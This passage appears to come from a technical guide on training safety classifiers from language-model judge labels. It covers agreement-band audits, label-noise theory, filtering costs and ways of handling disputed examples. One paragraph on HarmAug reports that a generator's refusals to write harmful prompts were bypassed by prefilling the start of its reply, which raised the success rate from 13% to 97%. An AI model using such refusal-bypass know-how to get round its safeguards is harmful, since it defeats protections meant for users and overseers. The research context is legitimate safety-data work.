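A builder can learn most of what they need to choose a threshold by having people check a sample from each agreement band, the group of messages that share a label and a vote split. Three judges and two labels give four bands. The checkers should not see the judges' votes, and a second person should label at least part of the sample, so that the builder can tell the judges' mistakes from the checkers'.

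Suppose that in the balanced pool, the judges share errors on 500 candidates, all of them harmless messages that every judge calls harmful, such as the counterfeit-money requests under the chemical-weapons policy. The builder doesn't know this and checks 200 messages from each band. Typical results would look like this:

| Band | Candidates | Errors in 200 | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
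| Harmful, 3 to 0 | 3,586 | 29 | 10.3% to 20.0% |
| Harmful, 2 to 1 | 1,884 | 27 | 9.4% to 18.9% |
| Harmless, 3 to 0 | 2,780 | 1 | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| Harmless, 2 to 1 | 1,750 | 33 | 12.0% to 22.3% |

Unanimous labels are clearly more accurate than split ones for "harmless" but not for "harmful", so a stricter threshold for "harmful" would discard data without improving accuracy. The builder should read the 29 errors before changing any threshold. Nearly all of them would be of the same kind, and the builder can fix them by telling the judges that this policy covers only chemical weapons and having them label the batch again. If the judges then labelled the 500 messages as accurately as ordinary ones, unanimous labels would be right 99.5% of the time for both "harmless" and "harmful".

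To estimate the error rate of everything a rule keeps, the builder weights each band by its size. For consensus on both labels, this gives

(3,586 × 14.5% + 2,780 × 0.5%) / 6,366 = 8.4%

Simply averaging the two error rates would give 7.5%, because it ignores that the worse band is larger.

The interval matters most when the audit finds nothing wrong. With no errors in n messages, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

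1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

If a check of 200 messages finds no wrong labels, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean 42 wrong labels in a band of 2,780. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% requires checking about 600 messages and finding no errors.

A small sample is also not enough to rank filters that make few mistakes. Hossain and colleagues checked judges on 100 to 200 trusted items before comparing filters, and went ahead only if the majority vote was wrong on at least 15 of them. They had every filter keep the same number of examples, because a filter can look more accurate just by keeping fewer.

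It also helps to ask the checkers how hard each message was, because a filter can raise purity by keeping only messages that any student would get right. *PADMÉ* had three people label examples at each stage of its filtering and rate their confidence from 0 to 2. The match between the synthetic labels and the human majority rose by 11 points over the stages, while average confidence rose by only 0.02. The filter seems to have removed wrong labels without making the data much easier. A sharp rise in confidence would have been a reason to loosen the threshold or generate more hard examples.

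The audit usually leaves two or three sensible settings, such as consensus for both labels, or consensus for "harmless" and a majority for "harmful". To choose between them, the builder has to train a student on each. Results vary with the random starting point, so each setting needs several runs. Three settings with three runs each make nine training runs. For a classifier like LionGuard 2, which trains in about a minute on an ordinary processor, nine runs take about nine minutes. The LionGuard 2 team needed 16 hours to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter guard, and nine runs of that length would take six days on one high-end graphics processor. A builder with a large student can run the comparison on a small one first, although the best threshold may differ between the two.

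The students should all be tested on the same human-labelled messages, including those the filter would have rejected. *Do Encoders Suffice?* trained students with and without its filter but compared them only on test examples with strong agreement among the judges, so its results don't measure how filtering affects performance on examples with weaker agreement. For the larger student, filtering raised F1 from 0.851 to 0.900 but lowered AUPRC from 0.960 to 0.922. F1 also rose and AUPRC also fell for the smaller student.

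The two measures conflict because F1 depends on the decision threshold. The larger student trained without the filter had a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 75.0%, so it flagged too few examples for a good F1. With a lower decision threshold, it might have matched or beaten the filtered student. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate decision threshold for each student, chosen on validation data. The test also left out the disputed examples, where the filter's effect on the student is hardest to predict.

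Differences between nearby thresholds will often be too small to measure. With 1,000 harmful test messages and a recall of around 80%, measured recall is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way. Comparing two students on the messages where they disagree can detect somewhat smaller differences. If the builder still can't tell two thresholds apart, they can choose based on other factors, such as the cost of generating replacements for the discarded examples or how many examples of the rarest harm remain after filtering.

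The chosen setting needs to be tested on messages that weren't used to choose it, because the best of several results is partly luck. Huang and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by randomly splitting their 2,000 payments in half 400 times, each time choosing the cutoffs on one half and measuring purity on the other. Average purity was 96.93% on the half used for choosing and 96.79% on the other, a difference of 0.14 points. The effect was small because many pairs of cutoffs gave almost the same purity, and it could be larger with a smaller gold set or more candidates. The researchers had also chosen their two models and prompts using the same 2,000 payments, and splitting those payments can't show how much that inflated the results.

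## How much data to give up for cleaner labels

An agreement filter discards correct labels along with wrong ones. In the running example, moving from majority labels to consensus removes 574 wrong labels and 3,251 correct ones. This is a good trade if the wrong labels would have hurt the student more than the correct ones would have helped it. If the errors are random, learning theory gives a fairly simple estimate of how many correct labels are worth giving up to remove one wrong label.

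### What a noisy example is worth

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied a learner that picks, from a list of possible rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Each label is wrong with the same probability e, which is below one-half, regardless of the example or the other labels.

Suppose a rule misclassifies a share d of all messages. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round:

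disagreement rate = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e)

If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the gap in disagreement rate between a perfect rule and a rule that misclassifies a share d of messages shrinks from d to d(1 − 2e). For example, when 15% of labels are wrong, a rule that misclassifies 10% of messages disagrees with 22% of the labels and a perfect rule disagrees with 15%, so the gap is 7 points instead of 10. The better rule still has the lower disagreement rate, but the learner needs more examples to tell the two rules apart.

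Chance variation in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of examples. To detect a gap that is 1 − 2e times as large, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples. In the version that Diochnos (2026) proves in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, the number of examples that is enough is

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2e)²]

Here N is the number of rules on the list, one of which must be perfect. The learner's error rate is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

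So n noisy examples are worth roughly n(1 − 2e)² clean ones. This is only a rule of thumb, because the theorem gives a number that is sufficient, and fewer examples may do. Later bounds need fewer examples to reach a small ε, but the one in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) has the same noise factor. For the running example, the formula gives:

| Rule | Examples kept | Wrong labels | Worth in clean examples |
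|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no filter | 10,000 | 15.0% | 4,900 |
| Majority of three, no filter | 10,000 | 6.1% | 7,718 |
| Consensus of three | 6,175 | 0.5% | 6,041 |

When labelling errors are random, keeping only the examples on which all judges agree works better than using a single judge, but worse than keeping every example with the majority's label. The label is wrong on 15% of the disputed examples, and at that rate they still help more than they hurt. By the same formula, removing them would help only if more than about 28% of their labels were wrong.

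### Why consensus can still win

LionGuard 2 found the opposite. Its classifier did best when trained without any disputed texts, most likely because errors on those texts are not random.

The theorem doesn't strictly require the same error rate for every message. Diochnos describes a looser condition, called Massart noise, under which the rate may vary between messages as long as it stays below one-half for each. Systematic errors break even this condition. If the judges mislabel most counterfeit-money requests, the rule that best fits the labels also gets those requests wrong, and training the student on more data of the same kind only reinforces the mistake.

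Adversarial errors are much more harmful than random ones. If an adversary can choose both the corrupted messages and their labels, no method can guarantee an error rate below ε once the share of corrupted examples reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is 4.8% for a target error rate of 5%. Judges aren't adversaries, so this limit is too pessimistic for a real panel, but it shows how much the formula depends on errors being random.

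Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, trained four small models to recognise tweets about specific security threats. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 11,451 training tweets, and experts labelled another 1,497. Llama was right on 90.25% of a sample of 400 expert-labelled tweets. If its errors were random, its labels would be as useful for training as about 7,400 clean ones, five times as many as the experts supplied.

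Yet all four students scored 1.1 to 2.3 points of F1 lower with Llama's labels than with the experts'. Their F1 with Llama's labels was between 92.4% and 93.3%, close to Llama's own 92.3%, as one would expect if they had learned its systematic errors. More data helped a little. When Kurniawan and colleagues used only as many of Llama's labels as there were expert ones, three of the students scored 2.9 to 3.3 points lower than with the experts' labels.

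When they added Llama's labels to the experts' to train the students, F1 fell by 2.3 and 1.5 points for two students and changed little for the other two. A builder who adds disputed messages to a unanimous set takes a similar risk. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because they also labelled the test set and had removed every tweet they disagreed on.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found that students trained on a model's labels stop improving earlier than students trained on human ones. They split the student's error into two parts:

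student's error ≈ (teacher's distance from the truth) + (student's distance from the teacher)

More data reduces only the second part. On a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, the student's macro F1 was 75.2% with human labels and 56.5% with labels from Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers then replaced the most doubtful labels with human ones. Macro F1 rose to 74.1% when they picked the labels that changed with the examples in the prompt, but only to 61.4% when they picked those on which the model's own probabilities were least certain.

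So the labels that changed between prompts seem to have included many of the most damaging errors. But correcting a label is different from dropping the example, and part of the gain may come from having more human labels. The teacher was also far weaker than current models.

Disputed labels can easily be bad enough to justify dropping them. In Kohli's experiment with nine judges, the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items on which at least one judge dissented. Using his error rates in the formula, all 1,000 items with majority labels are worth about 194 clean ones, while the 319 unanimous items alone are worth about 213. These numbers are rough because the formula is for two labels and his task had three.

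The class mix could also reverse the result, even with random errors. LionGuard 2 used mostly harmless comments and balanced the classes after the vote. Suppose three independent judges label the previous section's pool of 10,000 real messages, 600 of them harmful. The majority labels 1,135 messages "harmful", and half of those labels are wrong. Adding an equal number of "harmless" examples gives a balanced set of 2,270 with an error rate of 25.4%, worth about 550 clean examples. Consensus gives a balanced set of 800, but its error rate is 4.0%, so it is worth about 680. A builder who asks a generator to make half the messages harmful mostly avoids this problem, because harmless messages then don't vastly outnumber harmful ones.

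### Changing the size and the error rate in one experiment

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) varied both the number of training messages and the share of wrong labels. They fine-tuned Laya, a 395-million-parameter model that picks an answer from a list, for tasks such as routing support tickets and rating their urgency. Qwen3.8-27B wrote the 2,818 training messages, and they kept a message only if the same model picked the intended answer in a second pass without being shown it.

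The researchers then corrupted some of the labels. In one version, they replaced a label with any other option at random. In the other, they made the errors systematic by always using the wrong option that models trained on clean labels were most likely to choose. To measure the damage, they fitted a curve to the runs with uncorrupted labels and used it to find how many clean messages gave the same accuracy as each corrupted run.

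| Wrong labels | Messages | Accuracy | Worth in clean messages | Share of messages used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,818 | 86.9% | 2,818 | 1.00 |
| 20%, random | 2,818 | 83.5% | 1,098 | 0.39 |
| 20%, random | 1,413 | 79.7% | 481 | 0.34 |
| 20%, systematic | 2,818 | 79.4% | 455 | 0.16 |

For an error rate of 20%, the formula gives 0.36, which lies between the two results for random errors. This match is partly luck. With 40% random errors, accuracy was 78.1%, roughly what 400 clean messages (about 0.14 of the total) would give, whereas the formula gives 0.04. Most of the tasks had three or more options, so the right label remained more common than any single wrong one, and the errors did less damage than they would with two labels.

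Systematic errors did more than twice as much harm as random ones at the same rate. Shared errors pass an agreement filter, so the filter can remove most of the wrong labels and still leave the more harmful ones.

Khan and Misri also looked for signs of which kind of label error occurs naturally. A model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. On questions with a list of options, it chose the most tempting wrong answer in 16 of 33 disagreements (48%), whereas random choice would give 27%. This suggests that errors in model-written labels tend to be systematic, though 33 cases are few. Each result with noisy labels comes from a single training run, the test messages came from the same generator as the training messages, and the tasks were not about safety.

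The student's small size may also help explain LionGuard 2's result. Its trainable part is a tiny classifier, which can represent fewer rules than a large model. In the theorem, fewer examples are needed when N is smaller, so the builder loses less by discarding data.

Wrong labels may also reduce the accuracy of small student models more. Khan and Misri trained a simple classifier, based on counts of words and letter sequences, on the same corrupted labels. A 20% rate of random errors lowered its accuracy by 6.9 points, compared with 3.4 for Laya, and a 40% rate lowered it by 19.5 points, compared with 8.7. LionGuard 2 uses a large model's embeddings instead of word counts, so it may be less sensitive to wrong labels than this classifier.

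The choice will often make little difference. On the fitted curve, doubling the clean messages from 1,200 to 2,400 adds about 2.5 points of accuracy. Going from 6,041 to 7,718 clean examples is only about a third of a doubling, so on a similar curve it would add less than one point, which is about the sampling error of a single run on a test of 1,065 messages.

### Paying for replacements

Real messages may be in limited supply, but a builder who generates messages can replace the ones the filter discards for as long as the budget allows. In the running example, getting 10,000 unanimous examples requires generating and judging about 16,200 candidates.

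cost per kept example = (generation cost + judges × judging cost) / retention rate

The builder pays to generate and judge every candidate, including those the filter discards. Dividing the cost per kept example by (1 − 2e)² gives the cost of the equivalent of one clean example. The next table sets the price of one judgement at 1 and compares generation costs of 10 and 1 per message.

| Rule | Per kept example, 10 to 1 | Per clean equivalent, 10 to 1 | Per kept example, 1 to 1 | Per clean equivalent, 1 to 1 |
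|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no filter | 11.0 | 22.4 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Majority of three | 13.0 | 16.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Consensus of three | 21.1 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

If a judgement costs less than about 40% as much as a message, the builder does better to have three judges label each message and keep every message. Above that, it is better to generate more messages and have each one judged once. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* comes to a similar conclusion about human workers. If examples are free, labelling more of them once each takes slightly fewer labels in total than taking a majority vote on each.

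With random errors, consensus is never cheaper than the majority rule, because both need the same candidates and judgements, and consensus then discards some of the candidates. This changes if enough of the disputed labels are wrong. If 40% of them are wrong in the running example, instead of 15%, consensus still costs 21.5 per clean equivalent at the 10 to 1 price, while one judge costs 27.2 and the majority rule 27.5. At the 1 to 1 price, one judge remains cheapest, at 4.9. But the formula treats every error as random, so it understates the cost of using a single judge, whose systematic errors no second judge has checked.

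Consensus also has an advantage when the size of the training set is limited, for example because training is slow. If the builder can train on only 10,000 examples, using unanimous ones is equivalent to training on 9,783 clean examples, while using majority-labelled ones is equivalent to training on 7,718.

Asking the judges one at a time saves money. Under the majority rule, the third judge matters only if the first two disagree. This happens for 25.5% of candidates, so the average number of judgements falls from 3 to about 2.26. At the 1 to 1 price, that cuts the cost of the majority rule from 5.2 to 4.2 per clean equivalent, almost the same as using a single judge. Under consensus, the builder can drop a candidate as soon as two judges disagree, but the saving is smaller because the first two usually agree.

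Actual prices can be very low. Kurniawan and colleagues paid $0.0158 for Llama 3.3 70B to label 400 tweets with a single digit each. At that rate, the 30,000 judgements in the running example would cost about $1.20. Judges that read long conversations or write out their reasoning cost much more, and a judgement can then cost nearly as much as a message.

The average retention rate also doesn't show that messages near the boundary can cost more to replace than easy ones. Suppose the panel agrees on 90% of the easy messages but only 30% of those near the boundary, like the question about reading a girlfriend's messages. At the 10 to 1 price, each kept easy message costs 14.4 and each kept boundary message costs 43.3. If the builder repeats the original order until the training set is full, most of the replacements that survive will be easy. To keep the original mix, the builder has to order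 three times as many boundary messages as easy ones for each example kept, and the boundary messages that survive may still be the clearer cases.

### What extra synthetic data bought in HarmAug

How much a builder should give up for more examples also depends on how much those examples improve the student. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as the teacher for a 435-million-parameter student. They started with WildGuardMix, an existing labelled dataset, and had a small language model write 100,000 new harmful prompts.

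The generator refused most requests at first. Writing the start of its reply for it raised the share of successful attempts from 13.0% to 96.8%. Without this, a builder would have to budget for more than seven times as many attempts per usable prompt.

Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful response to each prompt. The teacher then labelled the prompt alone and with each response, and the student trained on the labelled examples without an agreement filter. The table gives the student's AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) on four tests.

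| Test set | WildGuardMix only | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.836 |

Average F1 rose by less than a point, from 72.7% to 73.6%, and nearly all of the gain came from the first two tests. The synthetic examples didn't help on the WildGuardMix test set, where the student already had plenty of similar training data. The extra data seems to have helped mainly by covering new kinds of messages. When Lee and colleagues grouped the prompts by meaning, adding the synthetic ones increased the number of groups from 65 to 332.

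In the same study, the student kept improving as the number of synthetic prompts rose from 20,000 to 100,000, but each addition helped less, perhaps because many of the prompts were redundant. Once the gains have slowed, a builder could probably discard a good share of the data with little loss in performance, provided the filter didn't remove whole groups of prompts.

HarmAug's results on soft labels differ from those of Hinton and colleagues. The student did best with hard labels, and raising the temperature of the teacher's probabilities made the student worse. One possible reason is that a higher temperature moves every label towards one-half, even for blatant messages, while soft labels add little information when there are only two classes. The experiment used one teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't show how well a panel's vote shares would work as soft labels.

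### Corrupting a classifier's labels on purpose

A trained classifier can also do harm when it labels text wrongly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured this for a classifier that removes unwanted material from the text used to train language models. The classifier marked each token as medical or not, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. New language models were then trained without learning from the tokens it marked as medical.

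The researchers simulated worse classifiers by flipping some of the original classifier's decisions at random. The original was wrong on 11% of tokens, so flipping 10% of its decisions raises the error rate to 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 18.8%. Even small increases made the filtering much less effective at keeping medical knowledge out, but further increases made less difference once the error rate was high. Lowering the decision threshold, so that the classifier removed more text, made up for some of the errors, but the models also lost more of their other knowledge.

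These flips changed the classifier's output, so they don't measure how many wrong labels it could tolerate in its own training data. Rathi and Radford came closer to testing this in another experiment in the same work. They used a classifier built on a weak, 13-million-parameter model to label text, and trained a classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model on those labels. The larger classifier became more accurate than its teacher when the labels were for single tokens, but was consistently worse when each label covered a whole document.

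Most safety classifiers give one label to a whole message, which is closer to the document case, so a builder can't count on a student to correct its teacher's mistakes, even when the student is the larger model. Guards that score every token, as HaloGuard 2.0 does, might do better, but harm often depends on the whole message, whereas a medical term does not.

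## What to do with the examples the judges dispute

In the running example, the three judges split on 3,825 of the 10,000 candidates. A consensus filter discards all of these, although the majority label is right for 85% of them. In a real pool, many of the disputed messages lie near the policy boundary, where the student most needs training examples. A builder can instead rewrite these messages, give them less weight, put them in a separate class or ask people to label them. The best choice depends mostly on why the judges disagreed.

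### What discarding costs

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) measures where annotators disagree in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three saw some kind of abuse and differed only on whether it was hateful or offensive. They disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts, the middle category, and 35.5% of normal posts, the easiest one. A consensus filter would therefore remove offensive posts at nearly twice the rate of normal ones.

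The same thing can happen to synthetic data. If the judges agree on 90% of easy messages and 30% of those near the boundary, as in the earlier cost example, filtering cuts the share of boundary messages from half to a quarter. The filter can also remove more harmless look-alikes than harmful messages, as in the earlier example with 1,000 pairs.

Filtering by agreement can remove almost all of a small group of messages. If the judges know a dialect poorly, they will probably disagree more often about messages written in it, and the student will learn little about how its speakers write. Astroware's translation checker rejected 29 of 30 accurate Amharic examples, so it would have removed nearly all of them from a training set. The overall retention rate barely shows such losses, because if a rare harm accounts for 100 of the 10,000 candidates and the filter removes 90 of them, the rate falls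 by only 0.9 percentage points. The builder should therefore calculate retention separately for each label, type of harm and language.

There is little direct evidence, however, that discarding disputed examples harms the student. LionGuard 2 did best without them. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on all the posts, including disputed ones, and it still matched the majority label on only 58% of disputed posts, compared with 80% of agreed ones. Part of that gap comes from the test labels, since a two-to-one majority may be wrong. They did not train a classifier without the disputed posts for comparison, so we can't tell whether including those posts helped.

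### Three causes of disagreement

Judges sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake. The third judge may have called the paracetamol question harmful because it misread a parent's worry as a request for a dangerous dose. The remedy is to correct the label and, if the judge keeps making the same mistake, to change its instructions or replace it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) found a similar mistake in DICES, the set of chatbot conversations rated for safety by people. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some marked safe responses as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Clearer instructions could prevent all of these errors.

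Judges can also disagree because an example is badly written. For instance, the generator may leave out whose phone the user wants to read, so each judge has to guess. The judges are not at fault and the policy may be clear, so the builder should rewrite the message or drop it.

The third cause is an unclear policy. The rule about accounts and devices doesn't cover the daughter who wants the photographs on her late father's phone, and better judges or better wording won't change that. Somebody has to amend the rule and have the judges relabel the affected messages. In DICES, some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The expert labels counted these responses as safe, but the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough.

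Oesterling and colleagues also point out that people may understand a policy the same way and still disagree because their values differ. They note that such disagreement is hard to distinguish from disagreement caused by an unclear policy, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. For a guard with a written policy, the operator has to make that choice, but a majority vote among judges settles it without anyone noticing.

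HateXplain offers some evidence that many disputes are not due to carelessness. Its crowdworkers highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs of workers who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58.2% shared more than half of their highlighted words. These pairs apparently noticed much the same words but drew the line between the two labels in different places. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) gives a similar example from a billing task, in which people following the same guideline chose different labels.

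*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) suggests that clear and borderline examples need different treatment. A person reviewed 442 cases in which a model had contradicted a dataset's label, and considered 205 of them borderline. The reviewer changed the dataset's label in 43.9% of the borderline cases but only 2.5% of the others. So the model was nearly always wrong on the clear examples, but its labels were not much less reliable than the dataset's on the borderline ones. The same person decided which cases were borderline and which labels to change, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated.

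Looking for patterns in the disputes can be faster than reading them one by one. *CoPE* (2025) has a language model paraphrase the policy, then labels the same content under both versions. People review the mismatches, revise the policy and repeat the process. A single mismatch may only reflect the model's sensitivity to wording, but many mismatches about the same subject suggest that the rule is ambiguous.

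Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a simple model to each judge's labels, using concepts that appear in the text, such as a mention of weapons, and compare the models to see which concepts each judge treats as unsafe. As a test, they instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the comparison recovered the difference. They also tested five ordinary language-model judges, every pair of which disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples about drugs and weapons. The simple models matched these judges' labels only 71% to 83% of the time, so they are better for finding patterns than for explaining a single dispute.

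### Rewriting the example after a debate

*BARRED* combines judging with repair. Its authors, at the company Plurai, use GPT-5 mini in every role. The procedure has five steps:

1. A generator writes a difficult example for a target label and gives a reason for the label.
2. An advocate argues for the target label and never changes its position.
3. Two judges label the example. One has instructions to catch as many violations as possible, and the other has instructions to apply the rule strictly.
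4. If both judges choose the target label, the example enters the training data. Otherwise, they read the other agents' arguments and judge it once more.
5. If they still don't both choose the target label, the generator receives their objections and rewrites the example for the same label. The new version goes through the same debate, and the builder discards it if it keeps failing after a set number of rewrites.

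Rewriting works well when the text doesn't match its label. In one case, the generator had to write a customer-service conversation that didn't reveal any employee's location, but it wrote one in which the agent gave the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the target label in both rounds, despite the advocate's arguments. In the rewritten version, the agent refuses to locate the technicians and gives the coordinates of two service centres instead.

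*BARRED* keeps only the rewritten version. But the judges had agreed that the first version broke the rule, so a builder could keep both, with opposite labels. The two conversations share most of their words and would make a useful training pair.

Debate can also expose a mistake. One judge accepted a research plan, then changed its answer after the other pointed out that the plan used a tool that wasn't on the permitted list. In another debate, about whether a user had repeated a question, the judges swapped answers, so they still disagreed.

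Rewriting works less well when the policy is unclear. One example described the symptoms of several kinds of conjunctivitis, and the judges disagreed in both rounds about whether this was health advice. The rewritten version leaves out the symptoms, which removes the dispute but doesn't settle whether a list of symptoms counts as advice. The student also can't learn the answer from this example anymore. A builder who uses this method should save the judges' objections and look for ones that recur.

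The ablation gives the accuracy of students trained on three versions of the data:

| Data | Human-labelled test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and rewriting | 85% | 99% |
| No verification | 58% | 65% |
| One model criticises and revises its own examples | 53% | 65% |

The benefit over unverified data is large. *BARRED*'s human-labelled tests have 112 to 200 examples each, so chance can't explain a gap of 27 points, although it could explain the gap between 58% and 53%. But the ablation appears to cover only one task, which the paper doesn't name, and it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the debate. Two judges who vote once without seeing each other's arguments might do as well, especially if the generator still rewrites the examples they reject. *Debate or Vote* (2025) isolates the effect of discussion by comparing debate with a majority vote, and *BARRED* needs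 a similar comparison.

Using one model for every role is another weakness, because giving it different instructions doesn't remove its consistent errors. The advocate may make this worse. In a debate about a text on flu vaccines, one judge first called it health advice, then changed its label partly because "both other agents" considered it purely informational. One of those agents was the advocate, which always argues for the target label, whatever the text contains. Judges should therefore weigh the advocate's reasons but not count its position as a vote.

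Still, the student models did well on human-labelled tests. GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 1,000 examples per task, equalled or beat GPT-5 mini on all four. The largest gap was on health advice, where GPT-4.1 nano scored 89% and GPT-5 mini scored 73%.

### Giving disputed examples less weight

A builder can also keep every disputed example but reduce its influence. If example i has weight wᵢ and loss Lᵢ, training minimises

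weighted loss = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

In the running example, if the errors are random, the best weight for the disputed labels is about 0.7 (1 − 2 × 0.15), compared with almost 1 for unanimous ones. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, this weighting makes the 10,000 candidates worth about 7,900 clean examples, compared with 7,700 at equal weights. The gain is small even under favourable assumptions. LionGuard 2 got better results from discarding disputed texts than from weighting them by vote share.

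*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of weight. Its guard, Tri-Guard, checks an AI agent's plan before the agent acts and outputs an instruction to proceed, revise the plan or refuse the task. GPT-5.4 generates the training feedback and decisions, and Sun and colleagues first discard any decision that contradicts the known label. They then weight each remaining example by the average log-probability of the words in GPT-5.4's answer, so less probable answers stay in the training data but count less.

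These weights don't measure agreement. An answer can have a low average probability because its wording is unusual, even if the decision is obvious, and a confident mistake can have a high average probability. Filtering against known labels probably does more to remove wrong decisions. Sun and colleagues report no comparison with equal weights, so it is unknown how much the weighting helps.

A weight also differs from a soft label. If two of three judges call a message harmless, a weight of two-thirds still pushes the student's probability of harm towards 0, only less strongly, while a soft label pushes it towards one-third. In the HateXplain experiment, soft labels based on the workers' votes didn't make the classifier significantly more accurate on disputed posts, but they reduced its average confidence from 0.71 to 0.65 when it misclassified posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive.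 This could help an operator who sends uncertain messages to a person, but it does little for one who has to block or allow everything automatically.

### Adding a third label

Some safety classifiers learn disputed examples as a separate class. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, trained its Qwen3Guard models to label messages "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is likely to be disputed across applications.

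To find such messages, Qwen divided its training data into two halves. On each half, it trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, which made one model stricter than the other. Both models then labelled the other half, and Qwen marked any message they disagreed on as "controversial". It later used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct labelling errors.

The report contradicts itself about which model is strict. It first says that doubling the share of safe examples makes a model more permissive, as one would expect, but then calls the model with extra safe examples the strict one. Anyone who copies the method should check on validation data which model is stricter.

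The method also doesn't quite match the definition. The two models are trained on the same labels and differ only in their mix of examples, so when they disagree, the message is close to their decision boundary, but two applications wouldn't necessarily need different answers for it. A badly written or mislabelled message could end up in the same class.

The advantage is that an operator can decide later what to do with the class. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard counts controversial messages as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts them as safe. The 8-billion-parameter model had these F1 scores on English prompts:

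| Test | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1% | 82.5% |

Qwen's headline average of 90.0% over seven tests uses the better mode for each test. Either mode alone averages about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, the best of the other guards in the comparison. So most of the advantage comes from matching the mode to each test's policy. An operator can do this too, but needs a gold set for their policy. An operator with only one policy to enforce may get much the same choice from an ordinary decision threshold.

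Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, used repeated labelling to build a third class, "borderline". They had GLM-5.1 relabel about 1.9 million examples from existing datasets and kept those where its label matched the original. They ran GLM-5.1 three more times on the rest. An expert checked the new label if all three runs supported it, and the example became "borderline" if the runs split.

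Three runs are a rough test. If GLM-5.1 has a probability p of answering "harmful" on each run, and the runs are independent, then

chance of a split = 3p(1 − p)

If GLM-5.1 labels a message three times, choosing one of two labels with probability p each time, the chance that its votes split is 75% when p is 0.5 and 27% when p is 0.9. A quarter of the most uncertain messages would miss the borderline class, while many that GLM-5.1 labels fairly consistently would enter it. Messages that GLM-5.1 misjudges every time never enter the class, but an expert may catch them.

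Borderline examples make up 5.5% of the final training set (44,763 of 811,897). Liu and colleagues chose that share when they balanced the classes, so it isn't the share of messages that were disputed. They didn't test a version without the borderline class, but they found it useful for deciding which examples should include written reasoning during training. Average F1 was 82.8% with reasoning on every example, 84.0% with reasoning on a random half and 85.6% with none. It was 86.0% with reasoning on all borderline examples and half of the rest. That is only 0.4 points better than using no reasoning, but it suggests that explanations are more useful on borderline messages than on obvious ones.

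### Looking for hard examples that the judges agree on

Some difficult examples are not disputed at all, and a builder can use these to replace part of what the filter removes. Li, Nag and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Less*, selected examples on which the teacher was confident and the student was not. They measured the student's uncertainty by its entropy, which for two labels is

entropy = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

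The student's entropy is highest when it gives both labels a probability of one-half. Li and colleagues recalculated this entropy throughout training and used only the examples where both it and the teacher's confidence exceeded moving thresholds.

On sentences from medical papers, this raised the student's accuracy from 69.0% to 73.5%, even though the student trained on only 3.7% as many examples, counting repeats. On four other datasets, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.5 points. None of the tasks involved safety, and the Llama teacher was weak by current standards. The teacher still had to label every example, so the method reduces training time but not the cost of labelling.

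The method discards any example the teacher labels with low confidence, so it can't keep a disputed message for training. For a safety classifier, it would favour messages like the girlfriend question, provided the judges agreed on the label and the student's confidence was still low.

Training on high-entropy examples is compatible with Apple's cleaning method, which removes high-loss examples, because entropy and loss measure different things. If the student gives the assigned label a probability of 50%, its entropy is at the maximum of 0.69 and its loss is also 0.69. If it gives the label 5%, its entropy is only 0.20 but its loss is 3.0. The first example is probably worth training on. A person should check the second one first, because the student confidently predicts a different label.

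### Spending 200 human labels

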